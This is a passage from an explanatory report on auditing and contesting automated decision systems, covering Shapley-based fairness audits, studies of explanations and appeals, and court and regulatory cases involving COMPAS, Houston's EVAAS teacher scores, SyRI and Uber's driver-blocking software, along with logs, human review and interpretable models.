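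A large set of explanations can reveal more about discrimination than a single one. Ferrara's doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), describes a method called the Equal Treatment Inspector. An auditor calculates the Shapley values behind many people's decisions, then trains a second model to predict each person's protected trait from those values alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the reasons behind the decisions differ between the groups.

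This can expose a proxy. At the removal company, everyone with a positive value for lifting is a man. It can also find differences that don't show up in approval rates. Suppose part-time work lowers women's scores by 0.1 on average, while a long stay at the same address raises them by 0.1. The effects cancel out, so women are approved as often as men, but the auditor's model could still distinguish many of the women's explanations from the men's. Women who work part-time and have recently moved are still disadvantaged, and other women's gains don't help them.

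Ferrara applies a demanding standard, treating any such difference as unequal treatment whether the model depends on the trait directly or indirectly. If women in the data earn less than men, their Shapley values for income will tend to be lower, and the auditor's model will detect this even though the lender applies the same income rule to everyone. A court would still have to decide whether the lender may use income this way, so the method is better at finding differences that need a justification than at proving discrimination.

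Another of Ferrara's methods is meant to separate the two by testing whether a protected trait is still linked to people's ranking after accounting for legitimate features. It needs the data and the final ranking but no explanations. Its result depends on which features the auditor accepts as legitimate. If part-time work is one of them, the disadvantage it causes women won't show up.

Every comparison of this kind is less reliable when groups are small. In a group of 20 people with a true approval rate of 50%, chance typically shifts the observed rate by about 11 percentage points. Auditors who look at narrow combinations of race, sex and age will therefore find many apparent disparities that are due to chance. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group and indicate when there is too little data for a conclusion.

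A single applicant can't make these group comparisons, because they have only one explanation and don't know anyone else's sex, race or result. A regulator, a consumer organisation or the lender could. Even if a comparison identifies the features behind a disparity, removing them may not fix it, as the US fair-lending tests showed.

### Do explanations make people more willing to appeal?

An explanation may give people grounds to challenge a decision but also persuade them not to. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. According to a press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale was 5.26 among participants given no explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among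 those told how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one.

The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court respected them. Whether the results are good news for courts, as the press release presents them, depends on which appeals people give up. In the interviews for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal," but participants also recognised that an explanation might show there was nothing to appeal against. Dropping a hopeless appeal saves everyone time. But the participants in the Dublin study were reacting to an imagined ruling, and the reported figures don't distinguish between sound rulings and mistaken ones. Explanations made people more accepting, but they could have the same effect when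 the court is wrong.

Appeals also have value even when they fail. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* discusses theories that contesting a decision both corrects errors and respects the dignity of the people involved. On that view, a court shouldn't treat a drop in appeals as a success in itself.

An earlier experiment did include a decision that people had good reason to challenge. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. Half saw a case based on a real woman in the German Credit data. The model refused her application but would have accepted it from a man. The other half saw the same case with sex left out of the model. Each half was split into four groups of 100, and each group saw a different type of explanation. The table shows the results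 for the sexist decision.

| Explanation | Wished to contest | Made a critical comment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 55% |
| Full list of points for each answer | 55% | 51% |
| Chart of Shapley values | 66% | 55% |
| Two counterfactuals | 37% | 38% |

People who saw counterfactuals made fewer critical comments than people who saw no explanation, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). The drop in their wish to contest was larger but not significant (p = 0.1), and the small rise with Shapley values could easily be chance.

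The counterfactuals covered only the size and length of the loan, because an applicant could change these features. They couldn't show that sex had mattered. The experiment is therefore evidence against counterfactuals chosen for recourse. People who read "You would have been approved if you were a man" would probably have reacted very differently.

One of the counterfactuals was also strange, because people who had asked for €1,500 read that the bank would have accepted them if they had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000. Selbst and Barocas expected people to find this kind of result suspicious, yet this group complained the least. People can spot a fault by intuition only if they stop to consider whether the result makes sense, and advice on how to get approved may distract them from doing so.

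Many developers test several kinds of explanation on users and keep the one users like best. John-Mathews warns that a bank that did this here would choose the counterfactuals, because they produced the fewest complaints, and would unintentionally hide the discrimination.

The explanations that did mention sex helped people with a higher education but made almost no difference to those without one. Among people with a higher education who saw the points or the Shapley values, 78% wished to contest the sexist decision, compared with 47% who wished to contest a decision in which sex played no part. Among those without a higher education, the figures were 36% and 32%. General objections, such as that a bank's decision should be more humane, give a reviewer little to check. They made up 43% of the criticisms from people without a higher education and 17% of those from people with one.

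## What has held automated decision tools to account in practice?

People have challenged automated decisions before courts and regulators for about ten years, with mixed results. The table lists five prominent cases.

| Case | Tool | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis, Wisconsin, 2016 | COMPAS, which scores the risk of reoffending | A defendant couldn't check a secret method that counted against him | He lost, but judges must receive warnings with the scores |
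| Houston teachers, Texas, 2017 | EVAAS, which rates teachers by their students' test results | Teachers couldn't check scores that threatened their jobs | The district settled and restricted its use of the scores |
| SyRI, The Hague, 2020 | A Dutch system that linked government data to flag possible fraud | The system invaded people's privacy and nobody outside could examine it | The court ruled against the legislation behind it |
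| Uber and Ola drivers, Amsterdam, 2023 | Software for detecting fraud, setting fares and allocating work | The firms withheld information, and Uber dismissed drivers automatically | The drivers largely won |
| Uber fine, Netherlands, 2026 | Software that blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings | No human took part, and drivers got too little information | A fine of €825 million, which Uber has appealed |

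The courts decided the four cases on what the organisations had kept secret, what people could check and whether a human had really taken part, rather than on a local explanation. The published grounds for the fine are similar.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing judge received a report that included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.

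The report warned that the scores weren't meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the judge's use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state. He said that he couldn't test the accuracy of a proprietary method, that his sentence wasn't individualized, and that COMPAS took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin.

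The court rejected all three arguments, mainly because the trial judge had independent reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Loomis also knew roughly what went into the scores. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, notes that the court relied on his ability to verify and dispute his criminal history. The court also accepted that including sex as a factor makes the scores more accurate, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

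The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel, the ruling requires the state to warn judges that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many black offenders as high risk. These warnings give judges reason to be careful, but they don't help anyone work out whether a particular score is wrong.

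A local explanation could have helped Loomis with one of his three complaints. If the developer had let his lawyers run COMPAS with only his sex changed, they would have learned how much his sex had raised his scores. But the court already knew that COMPAS used sex and thought this was justified, so the size of the effect would not have settled the argument. No explanation of his scores would have answered the expert's question about the comparison group.

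### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

From 2011, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a statistical system called EVAAS. It then converted each score into an index:

Teacher Gain Index = value-added score / standard error

The index is the score divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the score is. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories, "well below". If two teachers both have a score of −3 but their standard errors are 4 and 1.2, their indexes are −0.75 and −2.5, so the first teacher is in the middle category and the second is in the lowest. A teacher who wanted to contest a rating would therefore need to check how both the score and the standard error were calculated.

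SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and withheld them even from the district. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the judge noted that the district had never audited the scores. The district conceded that teachers who tried to reproduce their own scores would necessarily fail. The teachers' expert also failed to reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

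The law in that part of the US requires a school district to explain a dismissal to a teacher in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Four teachers had received letters that cited insufficient student growth, "as reflected by value-added scores", as a reason. This may well have been the true reason, but it gave them no way to find a mistake. According to Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers*, the district also provided summary reports and lists of the students linked to each teacher. A teacher could use such a list to spot a student they had never taught, but not to find an error in the software or in other students' results.

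The judge allowed the claim about unfair procedure to go ahead. The district settled that October, before the evidence could be tested at trial. According to a union press release reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the main term is that the district won't use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers can't independently test or challenge them. The district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the union AFT. SAS kept its secrets, and nobody established whether any teacher's score was wrong.

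The teachers needed an independent recalculation of their scores, which requires the scoring method and the results of all the students in the comparison. LIME or SHAP would have been a poor substitute because both take the software's output as given. If a bug had lowered a teacher's score, either tool would have explained the incorrect score faithfully.

### A fraud system that the state kept secret

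The Dutch government used SyRI to combine data from different agencies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't check the state's description of how SyRI worked, and this counted against the state. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the secrecy disadvantaged the defendant.

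An explanation of one person's result would have contributed little, because the court was assessing the legislation. People also had no reason to ask for an explanation if they didn't know that SyRI had flagged them.

### Dismissed by software in Amsterdam

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers for Uber and a rival firm, Ola. One concerned four Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said its fraud software, which applied dozens of rules, was only the first step. It said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and that internal protocols required them to consider other facts.

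The court held that software alone had dismissed three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The fourth driver had received a message describing the suspicious behaviour and then had an interview with Uber. The interview was enough to make human involvement plausible, so his claim failed. Uber's protocols were the same for all four drivers, but its evidence of what had happened differed.

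*Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note (Metikoš, 2023), reports that the court also ordered Uber and Ola to disclose the factors considered and their weights "at an aggregate level", with enough information for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The firms objected that this would reveal trade secrets, but the court considered a complete refusal neither proportionate nor necessary. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers in Ola's case had asked about a fraud probability score and an "earning profile".

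Uber could have reported the weights using averaged SHAP values, although a rule-based system may be easier to explain by describing its rules. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, aggregate weights alone are unlikely to satisfy EU law. Courts have also begun to order explanations of individual results. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions that a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

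Uber did not explain its software's decisions even after drivers won the right to an explanation. The drivers' union, ADCU, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber sent two of the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the factors or logic in the software. In October 2023 a judge ordered Uber to pay penalties of €4,000 a day, which had accrued for the equivalent of 146 days, and refused to cap them. One driver's case ended with Uber apologising and admitting a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making in court*.

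Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to information to decisions made solely by software. Under that reading, a firm can rely heavily on an algorithm and owe no explanation, as long as a person makes the final decision.

### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

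Uber disputes some of this. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision, describes fraud flags for unnecessary detours and for accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) notes that neither side had published the full decision when the AP announced the fine. The appeal is still pending.

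A local explanation would not have fixed either violation. The first was the lack of human involvement, and a driver who knew why the software blocked them would still have lost their income without a person reviewing the case. The second was a breach of Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires a general notice rather than an explanation of an individual decision.

The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to PPC Land, so it is a real consequence in Bovens's sense if it survives the appeal. But it doesn't compensate the drivers, who complained in 2020. PersonalData.io, a digital rights group that helped them, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation.

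### Records, outcome statistics and independent tests

Logs could probably resolve the dispute between Uber and the AP about permanent deactivations if they recorded who or what closed each account, which an explanation of the model can't show. A useful log would also keep the input data, the model's version and output, and any change a human made.

Records also show whether the data were true. Being able to check this was the one protection the Wisconsin court could point to for Loomis, but it only works for people who know which entry to check. A local explanation can help them find it. A driver may have thousands of trips on file, and an explanation that lists three supposed detours shows which trips to look up. If the usual road was closed on those days, the driver has good grounds for a challenge. The evidence would come from the trip and traffic records, but the driver might never have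 looked for it without the explanation.

Outcome statistics instead show how a tool affects people in general. The Houston school district denied dismissing teachers solely for low scores. But it had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and its own figures showed that 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them had left in three successive school years. Together with the dismissal letters, these figures helped convince the judge that the scores posed a realistic threat to teachers' jobs.

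Statistics can also show whether a score means what its users think. Suppose 60% of people with a COMPAS score of 8 reoffend in the state where the developers tested it, but only 40% do in Wisconsin. A local explanation of an 8 would be the same in both states because the model is the same. Only data on what happened to people in Wisconsin could reveal that judges there were overestimating the risk. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court allowed judges to use the scores even though it knew nobody had done this work.

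Such figures provide little information about any one person, though. Uber's figure of 126 drivers may show that people rarely lose their accounts over low ratings, but it doesn't show that any of the 126 deserved to lose theirs.

Independent testing can establish whether the software does what its maker claims. The Houston opinion separates two questions that people often confuse: whether SAS had calculated a score correctly by its own method, using the right data and working software, and whether a correctly calculated score measures good teaching. A tester could check the scoring by feeding the software invented students with known results and comparing its scores with ones calculated separately. Checking whether the scores measure good teaching requires evidence about teaching from outside the software.

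Explanations can be useful as leads for a tester to check. If one appeared to show that a teacher's score fell when a student's marks rose, the tester could rerun that case and, if the result held up, look for the cause in the code.

### Human review

A human reviewer can consider facts that the model never received, such as a driver's account of a trip. This is the best reason for the law's emphasis on human involvement, since no analysis of the model can reveal a fact that isn't among its inputs.

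It is difficult to tell whether a person has really reviewed an automated decision or only signed it. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). According to PPC Land, the AP's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted.

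Records of what reviewers did can show whether they meet this standard. Suppose an outside check finds that 5% of a firm's fraud flags are wrong. If its staff reviewed 1,000 flags, about 50 were probably mistakes. Staff who confirmed all 1,000 either lacked the information to find the mistakes or weren't really looking. A local explanation might help by showing reviewers which trips triggered the flag. It might also make them trust the software too much, so a firm should measure whether its reviewers catch more mistakes with explanations than without.

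Some reviews are almost impossible to check. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may be true, but nobody can rerun the hearing without the scores.

Review also depends on people asking for it. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

### Models simple enough to read

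Rudin, who argues that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong, would rather replace the black box. Her best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS. It predicts that someone will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- they are a man aged 18 to 20;
- they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three prior offences;
- they have more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than 130 factors. A defendant could see which rule applied, check the number of prior offences and object to the use of sex as a factor, without needing an expert or a trade-secrets dispute.

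Anyone who reads a readable model's rules can also see how it treats other people, which local explanations often can't show. In our example, the lender's original model and its capped version produced identical explanations for the refused applicant, but anyone who read both sets of rules would see that one refuses people who earn more than 100.

Rudin claims more broadly that complex models usually have little or no advantage over simple ones on tables of meaningful features, such as age or income. She reasons that if many different models are about equally accurate on the same data (predictive multiplicity), at least one of them is probably simple. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a given problem or that a developer will find it.

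The credit study by Blattner and colleagues offers some support. The small neural network was no more accurate than the logistic regression on the same features. But gradient boosting, which had many more features, did better than both. If we pick one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the logistic regression ranks the defaulter as riskier 82% of the time, and gradient boosting 87%. The study doesn't separate the effect of the additional features from that of the more complex model. It also didn't test the best readable models available.

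In a 2025 test by AlMarri and colleagues, gradient boosting beat far larger language models on tabular data, so bigger models are not necessarily better there. But the gradient boosting model still used too many trees for anyone to read.

Rudin accepts one objection to readable models, that building a good one can take more computing and expert work than training a black box. Readable models may also have drawbacks for applicants. In the credit study, approval rates for minority and white applicants were closer together under gradient boosting than under logistic regression. A lender that switched to a simpler model could therefore make its decisions easier to contest but less equal, unless it also worked on the disparity.

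Suppliers object for a different reason. It is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. This explains why a company might prefer secrecy, but not why a court or a school district should accept it. A public body can refuse to buy a tool that people can't check. The campaign group EFF goes further in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), arguing that any system a government uses for consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable.

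Secrecy is easier to defend in fraud detection. If Uber published the exact pattern that triggers a flag, some drivers would learn to evade it. A firm could show the rules to a judge or regulator in confidence, which would protect the system, but drivers would have to rely on someone else to examine it.

Readable models also work poorly on some kinds of data. A short list of rules about individual pixels or words would not recognise a tumour, and it would make little sense to a patient. Even for tabular data, a readable model can be long. A scorecard with 100 entries can be inspected, but most applicants would still want to know which entries lowered their score the most. The lender can work this out directly from the scorecard, without sampling or a surrogate model, though it still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

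A readable rule can still lead to an unlawful decision. People can understand the rule "Remove every driver whose average rating stays below a set number" without an explanation method. But if software applies it with no human involved, the AP's main objection to Uber's system still applies.
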